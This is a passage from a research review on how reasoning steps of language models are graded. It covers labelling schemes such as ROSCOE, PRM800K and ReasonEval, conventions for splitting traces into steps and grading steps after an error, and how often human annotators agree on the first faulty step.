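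Graders can assign a single label quickly, but a negative label does not show whether the step contains a false fact, an arithmetic error, or an unreasonable plan.

Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, recovered two separate grades from these labels. They trained models on PRM800K to estimate the probability of each label for a step, and combined the probabilities into two scores:

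$$\text{validity} = p_{\text{positive}} + p_{\text{neutral}} \qquad \text{redundancy} = p_{\text{neutral}}$$

If a model gives a step a 15% chance of being positive, 80% of being neutral and 5% of being negative, the step's validity is 0.95 and its redundancy is 0.80. A whole solution gets the validity of its least valid step and the redundancy of its most redundant step. Xia and colleagues call this method ReasonEval, and researchers still use it. For example, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (2026) uses ReasonEval scores to compare two methods of training models to write shorter traces.

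ReasonEval has no separate grade for grounding. Its redundancy score covers only correct steps, so an unnecessary wrong step counts as invalid but not as redundant. In *PRMBench* (2025), a benchmark for process reward models, graders give each step separate scores from −1 to +1 for validity and redundancy, so a step can score badly on both.

ReasonEval is much better at finding invalid steps than redundant ones. Xia and colleagues measured this with the AUC, which is 50 for guessing and 100 for always ranking a faulty solution below a sound one. Their largest model scored 90.8 for invalid steps and 62.7 for redundant ones. They attribute the gap to the ambiguity of redundancy, but the labels may also contribute. Xia and colleagues take "neutral" to mean correct without progress, as in the appendix. If any raters used it for misleading or doubtful steps, as in the main text, the redundancy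 score would include those steps too.

Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria in the literature into four families. Factuality is what this report calls grounding, validity means freedom from logical errors, coherence means that earlier steps meet a step's preconditions, and utility means that the step contributes to the correct answer. The families are suitable for organising other people's work but too broad to serve as instructions to raters. Validity, for instance, covers both studies that require a step to follow from earlier ones and studies that only require it not to contradict them. Redundancy has no family of its own and would count as a lack of utility. A missing step would count as incoherence in whichever later step needed it.

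### Twelve pens under three schemes

The differences are easier to see in a short invented example. Three pens cost £2. What do 12 pens cost? A model writes:

1. Three pens cost £2, and we need the price of 12 pens.
2. Shops often charge less per pen when you buy in bulk.
3. Twelve pens are 12 ÷ 3 = 4 times as many.
4. So 12 pens cost 4 × 2 = £8.

The answer is right. A rater who applied the definitions literally, with the appendix version for PRM800K, would give these grades:

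| Step | ROSCOE | PRM800K | Lee and Hockenmaier's families |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restatement | No error | Neutral | Fails utility, passes the rest |
| 2. Bulk prices | Hallucination | Negative | Fails utility, passes coherence; factuality and validity depend on the definition |
| 3. Four times as many | No error | Positive | Passes all four |
| 4. The price | No error, or possibly a coherency error | Positive | Passes all four |

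The restatement passes in ROSCOE because of how the questions are worded. A step is redundant if it contains information that the answer does not require, and a repetition if an earlier step contains the same information. The restatement is neither, because the answer requires the price and there is no earlier step. It would be positive under PRM800K's main text, since it is correct and reasonable.

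The schemes differ most on the remark about bulk prices. In ROSCOE, hallucination covers information that is absent from the problem and either irrelevant or wrong, so the remark can count as hallucination even though many shops do give such discounts. Under PRM800K's appendix, the remark is negative if the rater finds it inappropriate in context, but under the main text it could be neutral as "subtly misleading". This choice also affects the label in ReasonEval, where a neutral remark is valid but redundant and a negative one is invalid. In Lee and Hockenmaier's families, the remark fails factuality if the question has to support it and passes if general knowledge is enough. It fails validity if it has to follow from step 1 and passes if it only has to avoid contradicting that step.

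The remark can even affect the grade of step 4. If bulk orders are cheaper, 12 pens should cost less than £8. The word "often" avoids an outright contradiction, but a strict ROSCOE rater could still decide that the steps do not form a cohesive story and mark the error at step 4, which gives the answer.

Utility depends on how a researcher measures it. Neither of the first two steps makes progress, but a capable model continuing from either would almost always reach £8. Both would therefore score nearly full marks under the method that counts successful continuations.

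Even "the share of good steps" is therefore ambiguous. For this solution, it is 75% under ROSCOE if step 4 passes. Under PRM800K, it is 50%, or 75% if neutral steps count as good. Step 2 is the bad step in both 75% figures, but the reasons may differ.

### One word, several meanings

"Coherence" has at least three meanings in this literature. In ROSCOE, it means that the steps do not contradict each other and form a cohesive story. For Lee and Hockenmaier, it means that nothing a step relies on is missing. *What Defines Good Reasoning in LLMs?* (Do, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to mean that a step follows logically from the steps before it, which is close to what others call validity. The same paper counts a step as "relevant" only if it both fits the question and addresses a necessary part of the solution. The restatement about the pens fits the question but would fail if a rater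 did not consider it necessary.

PRMBench counts a step as redundant if the solution could do without it, whereas *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), in its grading instructions, uses the word for a step that adds no new information. The remark about bulk prices is redundant only in the first sense, because it adds new information that the solution doesn't need.

An example in the same instructions shows how the meaning of "validity" varies. A solution to "What is 15% of 80?" contains the line 0.15 × 80 = 120, followed by "Therefore the answer is 120". The second line follows from the first, but the instructions treat it as invalid because it passes on the error, so "valid" here means roughly "true".

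In ROSCOE, "factuality" covers only conflicts with the question, such as a step that changes a person's name. ROSCOE counts errors of general knowledge as commonsense errors. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) rates the whole solution's factuality from 1 to 5, and its definition covers false facts, unsupported claims and misreadings of the problem. A score of 3 could mean that the model got some facts wrong, or that it made claims that may be true but lack support.

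The most confusing word is probably "faithfulness". It often refers to causal faithfulness, but Lee and Hockenmaier also describe wrong steps that lead to a right answer as "unfaithful reasoning". One of ROSCOE's automatic scores with this name measures how similar the steps are to the text of the problem. For a solution with steps $h_1, \dots, h_N$ and a problem with sentences $s_1, s_2, \dots$, it is

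$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1+\max_j \cos(h_i, s_j)}{2}$$

where the cosine compares numerical representations of the two sentences. A step gets a high score if it closely resembles some sentence in the problem. "Three child tickets cost 18 dollars" would probably do about as well as the same sentence with 15.

### Do the criteria go together in practice?

Most of these distinctions would matter little if steps that passed on one criterion nearly always passed on the others. Researchers could best test this by having the same people rate the same steps on every criterion, then reporting how often the grades agree. Golovneva and colleagues collected suitable data, but they published separate counts for each type of error, which don't show which errors occurred together.

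Do and colleagues come closest. They had six experts in mathematics education rate every step for relevance and coherence. Three experts rated each of two sets of 100 solutions, half of which contained a mistake. The correctness labels came from earlier datasets and so from different people. This makes the study less suited to measuring how one person's ratings relate to each other, but it also means that having just marked a step as wrong could not influence the rater's grades for relevance and coherence.

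Most correct solutions had relevant and coherent steps throughout, but a substantial share of the flawed solutions also met one or both criteria. This would be expected if a model can make a mistake in the middle of a sensible plan.

Do and colleagues then looked at flawed solutions to grade-school problems. Of those whose steps were all relevant and coherent, 52% reached the right answer, compared with 24% of those with at least one irrelevant or incoherent step. The two criteria thus seem to provide information beyond whether a solution contains an error. But the set had only about 50 flawed solutions. If half of them met both criteria, the comparison would be between 13 right answers out of 25 and 6 out of 25, and much of that difference could be due to chance.

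They also told two models to keep every step relevant and coherent, and accuracy on two sets of competition problems rose by 1.1 percentage points on average. Each set has 30 questions, so the gain is about a third of a question per set, which is weak evidence that the criteria improve reasoning. Five of the six experts said it was useful to rate relevance and coherence separately from correctness, and the sixth was neutral.

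### Is the lack of a common standard a failing?

Some researchers blame immature practice. Lee and Hockenmaier find existing practice highly inconsistent and argue that this has fragmented progress. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning*, also call the criteria fragmented and propose a single scheme for long traces with many branches. It covers the efficiency and effectiveness of both the overall structure and the individual steps. For example, a trace that keeps reopening settled questions has an inefficient structure even if each step is concise and correct, a fault that most step-by-step schemes would miss.

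Zhang and colleagues had a language model compare pairs of traces on the four parts and then choose an overall winner, using only traces with correct answers. They trained a reward model on these choices, and selecting traces with it improved results by up to 19.3%. A combined judgment of quality can therefore be useful, though the result does not show that these four parts are the right ones. The part for the effectiveness of individual steps also groups bad arithmetic, contradictions and unsupported claims, which a fact-checker would have to separate.

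One argument for having several standards is that people use the grades for different purposes. Nwadike and colleagues recommend focusing on validity because it bears most directly on whether a model can reason. Where possible, they want mechanical checks, such as redoing the arithmetic or replaying an agent's tool calls, instead of a rater's sense of what is plausible. Xia and colleagues care about redundancy because superfluous steps can mislead school pupils and use extra computing power. Someone who checks a medical answer against its sources needs a grade for grounding, and has little reason to penalise a repeated sentence.

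This is a good argument for choosing or weighting criteria differently, but it does not justify giving "coherence" three meanings, or defining "neutral" in two ways in the same paper. Researchers could agree on definitions and publish a separate grade for each criterion, and readers could then use the grades that matter to them. The main drawback is that raters would need more time, because they would answer several questions about each step instead of one.

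Even with agreed definitions, graders would still have to use judgment. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* requires every step to be relevant but acknowledges that relevance is subjective. Lee and Hockenmaier regard coherence as more subjective than their other criteria, because people disagree about what a solution may take for granted. They cite the statement "A part of something is present in that something", from a collection of science explanations, which annotators marked as a necessary step in one dataset and as unnecessary in another. Either judgment could be right, depending on how much the reader already knows.

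## Where does one step end, and how should the steps after a mistake be graded?

The trace has to be divided into steps before graders can apply these criteria, and the division affects the grades. The solution to the ticket problem had four lines, two of them wrong, so treating each line as a step makes half of the steps correct. If the model had written the same text as two paragraphs of two lines each, both paragraphs would have contained a mistake, and no step would have been correct. The solution contains an error either way, but the share of correct steps and the position of the first error depend on how it is divided.

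### Ways of cutting a trace

*TRACES* (2026) notes that researchers have no agreed definition of a step. Most split the text at blank lines, because models tend to leave one between thoughts. A program can do this instantly, but the result depends on how the model lays out its text. As *StepWiser* (2025) describes, models often put an explanation in one paragraph and its equation in the next, so this method splits one logical step in two. Wang and colleagues split only at blank lines that follow a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, which works better for code and long algebra.

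Layout also varies between models. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which tests a statistical measure rather than human grades, used the same blank-line rule to divide four models' output into steps. Its prompt asked for each step on its own line but didn't mention blank lines. The study had to exclude 0.2% of the steps from Qwen, which added blank lines anyway, and 14.0% of those from Mistral, which did not.

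Splitting a solution at every sentence makes layout less important, but a step in mathematics often takes several sentences. Graders would also have to label sentences such as "Let me check this", which are neither right nor wrong.

Researchers can also have the model mark its own steps. Yeadon and colleagues told their models to number the steps and put one logical operation in each, and Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to write one step per line. But models do not always use such a format sensibly. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, asked three leading models of the time for stepwise solutions to 80 olympiad-level problems. They kept 200 of the 240 solutions and dropped the rest for faults such as having only a few long, dense steps. The benchmark therefore leaves out some of the solutions that are hardest to grade by step.

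Researchers can also cut a trace into logical units, usually with the help of a language model. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this because its solutions, which came from twelve models, had steps of very different sizes. Some solutions used blank lines so often that many steps were short and incomplete, while others had long paragraphs that each combined several steps, so graders would have struggled to apply one standard to both. The researchers replaced every line break with a space and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct insert new paragraph breaks without changing the words.

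The model changed the words anyway in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Zheng and colleagues removed solutions whose final answer had changed, but this check would miss a change in the middle. For example, a model that copied "3 × 5 = 18" as "3 × 5 = 15" would remove a mistake that graders are supposed to find. Wang and colleagues decided against using a model partly for this reason and partly because it may split the same long trace at different points each time.

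A program that splits reasoning at words that typically open a new thought, such as "now", may be a good substitute for a language model. In *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought* (2026), 91.5% of such a program's units matched a language model's, and nearly all the others were too large.

The choice of splitting method matters most for long traces. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, counted every non-empty line as a step in traces that Qwen3-8B wrote for AIME problems. The median trace had 330 steps for the 2024 problems and 405 for the 2025 problems, with just over 20 words per step. Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, trained a model to divide its own long solutions into logical units. For the 2024 problems, they report an average of 26 steps of about 500 tokens (words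 or parts of words) each. The solutions came from different models, but most of the difference in step counts is probably due to how the solutions were divided.

Few people could carefully grade 400 lines one by one. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 group the paragraphs of long traces into sections that each cover one subtask. Their benchmark, DeltaBench, has 1,236 traces with an average of 16 sections. Annotators grade whole sections, but when a section contains an error, they also record where it first appears, explain it and correct it. This seems a good compromise, because the sections are large enough to read and the location of the error is still precise.

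### Does step size change the labels?

The most direct test would be to have the same people grade the same traces divided into steps in two different ways. Such evidence is scarce, and *Revisiting the Uniform Information Density Hypothesis in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that researchers have done little to validate their methods of dividing traces. The closest results concern other kinds of labels or automated graders.

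*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) labels the parts of a trace by the mental process they show. In a sample of 100 traces, splitting by sentence instead of by paragraph raised the average number of units per trace from 112 to 182. The share of units that showed only one process rose from 73% to 89%, but the overall mix of processes changed little, with the largest shift about 6%.

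Correctness labels are probably more sensitive to step size, because one wrong sentence makes the paragraph wrong. If 2% of sentences contain an error and the errors are independent, almost 10% of five-sentence paragraphs will contain at least one.

Step size seems to matter less when graders only have to choose the best of several solutions. Yang and colleagues had four process reward models pick one of ten solutions to each of 30 AIME problems. They split the solutions into steps in two ways, at blank lines and at words that signal reflection. Each model's number of correct picks differed by at most one between the two methods.

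Larger steps should also make graders agree more often on the location of the first error. In the physics pilot, pairwise agreement on the location rises from 43.4% to 64.3% if neighbouring steps count as a match. Larger steps would have merged some of those neighbours, making the annotators look more reliable even though their judgments were the same.

### Grading the steps after a mistake

Once a solution has gone wrong, later steps may follow perfectly well from a false result. Take an invented problem: if 2x + 1 = 7, what is 4x + 5? A model writes:

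1. Subtract 1 from both sides: 2x = 6.
2. Divide by 2: x = 2.
3. So 4x = 4 × 2 = 8.
4. Add 5: 8 + 5 = 17.
5. As a check, double the equation in step 1: 4x = 12, so 4x + 5 = 17.

Step 2 should give x = 3. Step 3 follows correctly from the wrong value. Step 4 contains another slip, since 8 + 5 is 13, and this slip happens to restore the right answer. Step 5 relies only on step 1 and is sound. The labels depend on the convention:

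| Convention | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade each step on its own terms | right | wrong | right | wrong | right | 60% |
| Also mark steps wrong if they build on a mistake | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right | 40% |
| Mark everything after the first error wrong | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong | 20% |
| Leave steps after the first error undefined | right | wrong | – | – | – | 50% of two steps |
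| Record only the first error | – | first error | – | – | – | – |

*Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026) grades each step independently of the steps before it. A step counts as a factual error if it makes at least one claim that is incorrect or unsupported by established knowledge. This suits medical facts, which are true or false regardless of the argument around them.

Pandit and colleagues also mark a step wrong if it derives from an earlier mistake. They took this strict rule from mathematics competitions, where a solution must be correct throughout to earn full marks. Yang and colleagues use a similar rule, but state that a later step counts as correct if it fixes the mistake or starts a new approach without errors.

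*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) avoids grading individual steps after an error, on the grounds that their correctness is ill-defined. Instead, it labels each prefix, meaning the question and all the steps up to a given point. A prefix is wrong if it contains an error, so every prefix after the first error is wrong too. In the example, the prefix that ends at step 5 is labeled "wrong" even though step 5 itself is sound.

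In all but an early phase of PRM800K, about 5% of the data, graders stopped at the first negative step and left the rest unlabelled. Lightman and colleagues chose this because they wanted a fair comparison with training on final answers, and labelling the later steps would have given the step-trained model a greater advantage. Stopping early also kept the cost down, and finding the first mistake is enough to show that a solution is flawed.

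Zheng and colleagues and Yeadon and colleagues record only the first error. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of later steps debatable, because a step can obey the rules of algebra while using a wrong value of x. (Their dataset numbers steps from zero, so the label for the example would be 1.)

Each convention loses some information. A record of only the first error leaves out the slip in step 4 that made the answer come out right. Under the strict rule, 780 of the 1,860 steps in *Hard2Verify* are wrong, but that count doesn't show how many separate mistakes the models made, since one early slip can make a dozen later steps wrong. Grading each step on its own terms marks step 3 "right" even though 4x is not 8.

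*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) uses a separate label, "accumulation error", for a step that is valid in isolation but relies on a wrong premise. Step 3 would get this label, and step 4 would count as a mistake of its own. This is the most informative of the schemes, and anyone could convert its labels into the simpler ones later. It also takes the most work, because graders have to identify the earlier steps that each step relies on.

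*Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* similarly has separate categories for correct and wrong conclusions from false premises. If "correct" means true, step 4 would count as a correct conclusion despite its bad arithmetic.

It is less clear that labels after the first error improve training. Yang and colleagues trained one reward model on all their labels and another on the same solutions with the labels cut off at the first error. The first model picked a correct solution for 396 of 500 competition problems and 7 of 30 AIME problems, compared with 390 and 6 for the second. When they trained the second model on extra solutions to make up for the missing labels, it scored 396 and 5. These differences are too small to show whether the later labels help.

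### Claims that the model later withdraws

Long traces are also harder to grade because models explore, backtrack and correct themselves. Yang and colleagues reproduce a trace in which a model works on a triangle ABC whose corner C lies on a 120° arc between A and B. The model writes that the angle at C is 60°, then that it is not necessarily 60°, and then settles on 60° again. The correct angle is 120°. A grader who treated the whole passage as one step would mark it wrong, while one who graded the three statements separately would mark the middle one right. If the model had gone on to find 120°, graders would have had to decide whether the original 60° still counted as an error.

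Yeadon and colleagues count a step as wrong if it commits to a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the model's own earlier reasoning, even if the model later repairs the claim. Trying an approach and abandoning it is not an error. For instance, a model can apply conservation of energy correctly and then drop the idea without penalty, but a step that applies the law incorrectly is wrong.

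The researchers settled on this rule through the pilot study, where exploratory reasoning was the largest source of disagreement. The rule spares graders from judging which mistake mattered most to the answer, a judgment they expected to be less reliable. But graders still have to decide whether a model has committed to a claim or is only considering it. "So x = 2" is a commitment and "could x be 2?" is not, but "x should be 2, let me check" could be either.

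If the eight errors that a model repaired or made while exploring did not count, the trace error rate on the physics questions could fall from 16% to as little as 10%. It might not fall that far, because graders recorded only the first error in each trace, and some of the eight traces may contain a later error.

Marking withdrawn claims is useful to readers who stop partway through a trace or copy a line from it. But the rule seems too harsh for judging the finished argument, because a model that writes down a mistake and corrects it gets a worse grade than one that leaves out both the mistake and the correction.

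Changing course should not count as an error in itself. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi had Qwen3-8B score how strongly each line of its own traces reconsidered or retracted earlier work. At fairly low score thresholds, 93% to 96% of the traces with correct answers to the 2024 AIME problems contained at least one reversal, as did nearly all of those with wrong answers. The difference was clearer in the last twentieth of a trace, where 4% to 5% of the lines were reversals when the answer was right, compared with 21% to 25% when it was wrong. The scores are rough because they came from a small model, but they suggest that graders should note where reversals occur.

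He and colleagues have annotators record whether each section contains an error, whether it is useful, and whether it includes a reflection and, if so, whether the reflection is correct. They report that about 68% of reflections were useless, meaning they did not lead to the right answer. That figure is probably too high for ordinary traces, because the researchers selected traces likely to contain errors.

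Under Yang and colleagues' rules, a false claim stays wrong even after a later step corrects it, and the correcting step is right. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) also counts false claims as wrong when they are later corrected. It labels each step by counting successful continuations, which can credit a wrong step because the model repairs it later. The researchers therefore have a language model look for such repairs, and they count a repaired continuation as a failure for the step that needed the repair.

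The treatment of withdrawn claims also affects how good a grader appears to be. Yang and colleagues gave three process reward models solutions that all ended in the right answer. The reward models' accuracy was 98%, 93% and 79% on solutions without errors, and 88%, 59% and 27% on solutions with self-corrected errors. Yang and colleagues regard the drop as a weakness of the reward models, but a grader who followed the physicists' rule would also have found an error in every corrected solution.

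### Turning step grades into one score

When each step is marked right or wrong, a solution can be scored by the share of its steps that are right, or it can be passed only if every step is right. The two methods can give very different results. In *Hard2Verify*, over half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

Process reward models usually give each step a probability of being correct, which allows other scores. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities, which gives the chance that every step is correct if errors are independent. ReasonEval uses the lowest score for validity. The average gives the expected share of correct steps. Three invented solutions show how much the choice can matter:

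| Solution | Product | Lowest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.950 |
| B: nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.951 |
| C: twenty steps at 0.96 | 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.960 |

Solution A is best by the product, and C is best by the other two scores. The product penalises length, so it also depends on how finely someone splits the trace into steps. A single doubtful step among many good ones has little effect on the average, and a model could raise the average by adding trivial correct lines.

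The choice between multiplying a solution's step scores and taking the lowest one may not matter much for picking the best solution from a single model. Lightman and colleagues got the right answer to 78.2% of 500 problems with the product and 77.6% with the lowest score, a difference of three problems.

The method of combining step scores matters more for solutions that correct themselves. If a model makes a false claim and later withdraws it, the claim's low score lowers both the product of the step scores and their minimum, however good the rest of the solution is. Yang and colleagues use the score of the last step instead, so a model that has recovered from a mistake can still get full credit.

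Graders' mistakes add up in the same way. If each label is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten labels on a ten-step solution are right only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. Under the rule that every step must pass, graders would therefore reject 40% of sound ten-step solutions and 74% of sound 26-step solutions. They would pass only about 3% of ten-step solutions with one wrong step, because they would have to miss that step and make no false alarm on the other nine. Real grading errors probably cluster in the harder traces, which would leave more solutions with all their labels correct than if errors were independent.

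## How reliably do people find the faulty step in mathematics and science?

How often graders make mistakes depends on what they have to decide. In mathematics and physics, two qualified people usually agree on whether a solution contains an error, but they name the same step as the first error only about half the time. There is less data on how well they agree about the kind of error, and it is harder to interpret. Most of the evidence comes from teams building training sets or benchmarks, who reported agreement, if at all, to show that their labels were good.

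### PRM800K: a million labels and no agreement figure

OpenAI paid contractors to grade GPT-4's solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, and released the labels in 2023 as PRM800K. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk about the project, Lightman (2023) put the total at about a million labels on 100,000 solutions to 12,500 problems. PRM800K is named for the roughly 800,000 labels that the team used to train its best reward model.

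To qualify, labellers had to grade 30 screening questions and match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time. In the first, much smaller phase of the work, labellers often rated several alternative versions of the next step, and they could write a correct one if all of them were wrong. In the second phase, they read complete solutions and stopped at the first mistake. The researchers picked convincing wrong solutions, which had an incorrect final answer but a high score from the latest version of their reward model. Experiments with smaller models suggested that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as it would be with randomly chosen solutions.

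In one released record, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). The model's first two steps set out its plan, and the labeller rated them neutral. In the third step, the model writes 200,000 as 2⁵ × 10⁴, which equals 320,000. The labeller rated this step negative, rated four alternative versions of it, and did not rate the rest of the solution. The labelling took 4 minutes and 38 seconds.

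PRM800K's labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution. Nearly all the second-phase solutions had wrong answers, so a labeller who compared a solution's answer with the correct one knew that there was a mistake and only had to find it. The dataset therefore provides little evidence of how well people can tell flawed solutions from sound ones, especially when the final answer is right.

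Lightman and colleagues also give no figure for agreement between labellers. The 75% was a pass mark for how well each labeller matched the researchers, though people sometimes quote it as agreement between labellers. Two labellers who each match the researchers on exactly 75% of steps could agree with each other on anything from 50% to 100% of them, depending on whether they make the same mistakes. Every labeller was given some of the same solutions for quality control, and the released data include an anonymous code for each labeller, so in principle anyone could work out how often they agreed.

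Another figure has an even weaker basis. *VersaPRM* (2025), which presents a reward model for many subjects, describes PRM800K as about 80% accurate. That may be about right, but the only source cited is a discussion on the project's GitHub page, not a measurement. The researchers use the figure to put their own machine-made labels in context. After checking 90 of their labelled solutions by hand, they estimated that about 75% of the whole set was labelled correctly, which they call comparable to PRM800K.

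### ProcessBench: three votes out of five

Zheng and colleagues kept a label in ProcessBench only if annotators agreed on it. The annotators had doctoral-level expertise in mathematics and had to complete a tutorial and pass an exam. Their task was to find the first error in each solution or say that there was none.

Some of the errors are easy to see once someone points them out. In one example, the model has to find an angle n between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. It correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but then claims that cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which has the wrong sign, and so gets the wrong answer.

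Many solutions were much harder to check, even for doctoral students in mathematics. They did not have to solve the problems, but when they were unsure of the right approach, they hesitated over their labels, which made them slower and their labels worse. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them the reference solutions but still told them to verify the model's work step by step. This probably improved the labels, but it also means that ProcessBench measures how well people find errors when they already know how to solve the problem.

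Three annotators labelled each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth annotator and, if needed, a fifth, until three gave the same label. They discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed. They also discarded the solutions (fewer than 1%) that had a wrong answer but in which the annotators had found no error. In total, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

The results for the 3,400 solutions that remained are as follows:

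| Source of the problems | Flawed solutions: first three annotators agreed | Clean solutions: first three annotators agreed | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade school) | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH (competition) | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench (olympiad) | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH (olympiad) | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

Agreement falls as the problems get harder. On Omni-MATH, 26.6% of the flawed solutions needed all five annotators.

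Agreement differs so much between flawed and clean solutions partly because annotators agreed on a clean solution whenever they all found no error. To agree on a flawed one, they had to choose the same step, and the flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average. Three annotators who were all sure a solution was wrong but blamed three different steps would count as disagreeing completely.

The voting rule also favours clean labels. If three of the five annotators find no error, one objects to step 3 and one objects to step 4, the solution enters the benchmark as clean. If three annotators find an error but each blames a different step, and the other two find none, the solution is discarded, even though most of the annotators considered it flawed. Errors that only the most careful readers notice are the most likely to be labelled clean. The researchers could catch such a mistake when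 the solution's final answer was wrong, because there had to be an error somewhere unless the answer key was at fault. They had no such check for solutions with a right answer.

The rates in the last column of the table do not describe today's leading models, because the solutions came from twelve open models in the Qwen and Llama families, none newer than 2024. Unlike Yeadon and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues also count a missing justification as an error if the solution's validity depends on it. The steep rise in the rates from easy to hard problems is more informative than any single rate, because Zheng and colleagues found it for all the models.

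### How discards and discussion inflate agreement

The agreement figures for ProcessBench cover only solutions on which three annotators eventually agreed, so they leave out the worst disputes. Across all four sets, the first three annotators agreed on about 66% of the solutions that Zheng and colleagues kept. They had disagreed on almost all of the discarded solutions, since otherwise there would have been no reason to discard them. Zheng and colleagues kept about 70% of the solutions, so the first three annotators agreed on roughly 0.66 × 0.70 = 46% of everything they labelled.

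Annotators agreed immediately on only 55.6% of the retained Omni-MATH solutions. The rate for all the solutions was probably lower, because the researchers presumably discarded more of the hard solutions than of the easy ones.

Discarding disputed cases leaves a benchmark with fewer doubtful labels, which makes it more useful for comparing automated graders. The graders' scores then apply only to errors that experts can agree on. Agreement on the remaining cases is also not a measure of how reliable people are, because a team that discarded every disputed solution could report perfect agreement however careless its annotators had been.

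Solutions can also be selected before any person sees them. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning about sound recordings, used two language models to label the steps of each trace. Two people then independently checked 200 traces on which the models had agreed completely. They agreed with each other on over 95% of the error positions and over 85% of the error types. These are among the highest figures for this kind of task, but traces on which two models agree are likely to be the easy ones. The check does support the paper's narrower conclusion that agreement between the models is a reliable signal for this group of traces.

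*LSR-BEN* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,595 solutions to problems in four sciences and five kinds of logical reasoning. The annotators had bachelor's degrees, in the relevant subject for the science problems, and had to pass a test. Three of them identified the first error in each solution, its type and why it was wrong, and they could skip solutions that were too hard for them. If they disagreed, each saw the others' labels and reasons and could either accept them or argue against them. In a second round, they read the replies and decided whether to change their minds. The researchers kept a solution if at least two of the three then agreed, and discarded about 15%.

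All three annotators agreed on between 72% and 92% of the retained solutions, depending on the field. (Sun and colleagues give an overall figure of 76.4%, but the nine fields average 81%, so there must be an error somewhere.) That looks better than ProcessBench, even though the annotators had less training in their subjects. But these figures seem to describe the labels after the discussion, when the annotators had had two chances to converge. Discussion can correct oversights, but it can also favor whoever argues most confidently, and we can't tell from the final labels which happened. Sun and colleagues also needed only two votes out of three, so their lower discard rate is not a sign of better annotators.

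Across the separate fields, agreement was lowest for problems that mix several kinds of logic, even though their solutions were the shortest, averaging 8.0 steps, and so offered the fewest steps to choose from. Agreement was highest for inductive reasoning, where solutions averaged 10.7 steps. The type of problem evidently matters at least as much as the length of the solution.

Pandit and colleagues relied on repeated review instead of voting. Most of their annotators had advanced graduate training in mathematics, and all had access to the official solutions. The researchers ran several pilot rounds with them and adjusted the instructions before the initial annotation. Each solution then went through three rounds of review. The whole process took over 500 hours for 200 solutions with 1,860 steps, or about 16 minutes per step. These may well be the most careful labels in the field. But the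 reviewers started from existing labels instead of grading independently, so the process does not show how closely two experts would have agreed on their own.

### Six annotators and 18 physics solutions

Yeadon and colleagues ran their pilot to find out what annotators could grade consistently, and published both the good and the disappointing results. They set aside nine questions, and the lead author annotated the solutions to three of them as worked examples and recorded a training video. Six annotators then independently graded 18 solutions to the other six questions. For each solution, they recorded whether the final answer was correct, which step contained the first error, how coherent the reasoning was, and what type of error the solution contained.

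Any two annotators agreed on the final answer 93.0% of the time on average, and all six agreed for 15 of the 18 solutions. Even checking the final answer takes some judgment, since under the main study's rules an answer of 0.18 does not necessarily match a reference answer of 0.175. Agreement was 85.9% on whether there was an error, but only 43.4% on the exact step.

The coherence and error-type ratings failed in a different way, because most judgments fell into one or two categories. A single coherence rating accounted for 92.2% of 103 judgments, so chance alone would produce at least 85% agreement. Two error types accounted for 74.5% of 98 judgments. Yeadon and colleagues dropped both ratings and kept only the final answer and the first error.

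The percentages are rough because they come from only 18 solutions. But the gap between how often graders correctly judged whether a solution had an error and how often they found the faulty step is too wide to be due to chance, and it appeared again in the main study with different graders.

In that study, Yeadon and colleagues compared physicists' labels with labels from language models. The physicists' 204 complete annotations covered 198 solutions, 24 of which were later dropped. At most six solutions had a second human grader, so the main study offers almost no evidence on how much people agree with each other.

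The models worked separately from the physicists. Claude Opus 4.8 annotated each solution, GPT-5.5 challenged its verdict, and Claude replied. GPT-5.5 also wrote its own annotation, and Claude gave a final verdict after seeing everything. The physicists and the models agreed on the final answer for 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, and on whether there was an error for 79.3%. Where both named a step, they chose the same one 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% for random guesses.

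Agreement on the exact step is no worse than agreement between people in the pilot. This fits the idea that locating the first error is hard for people as well as models. But the two figures come from different solutions and were counted differently, so they do not show that models locate the first error as well as physicists do.

### Mathematics proofs in late 2026

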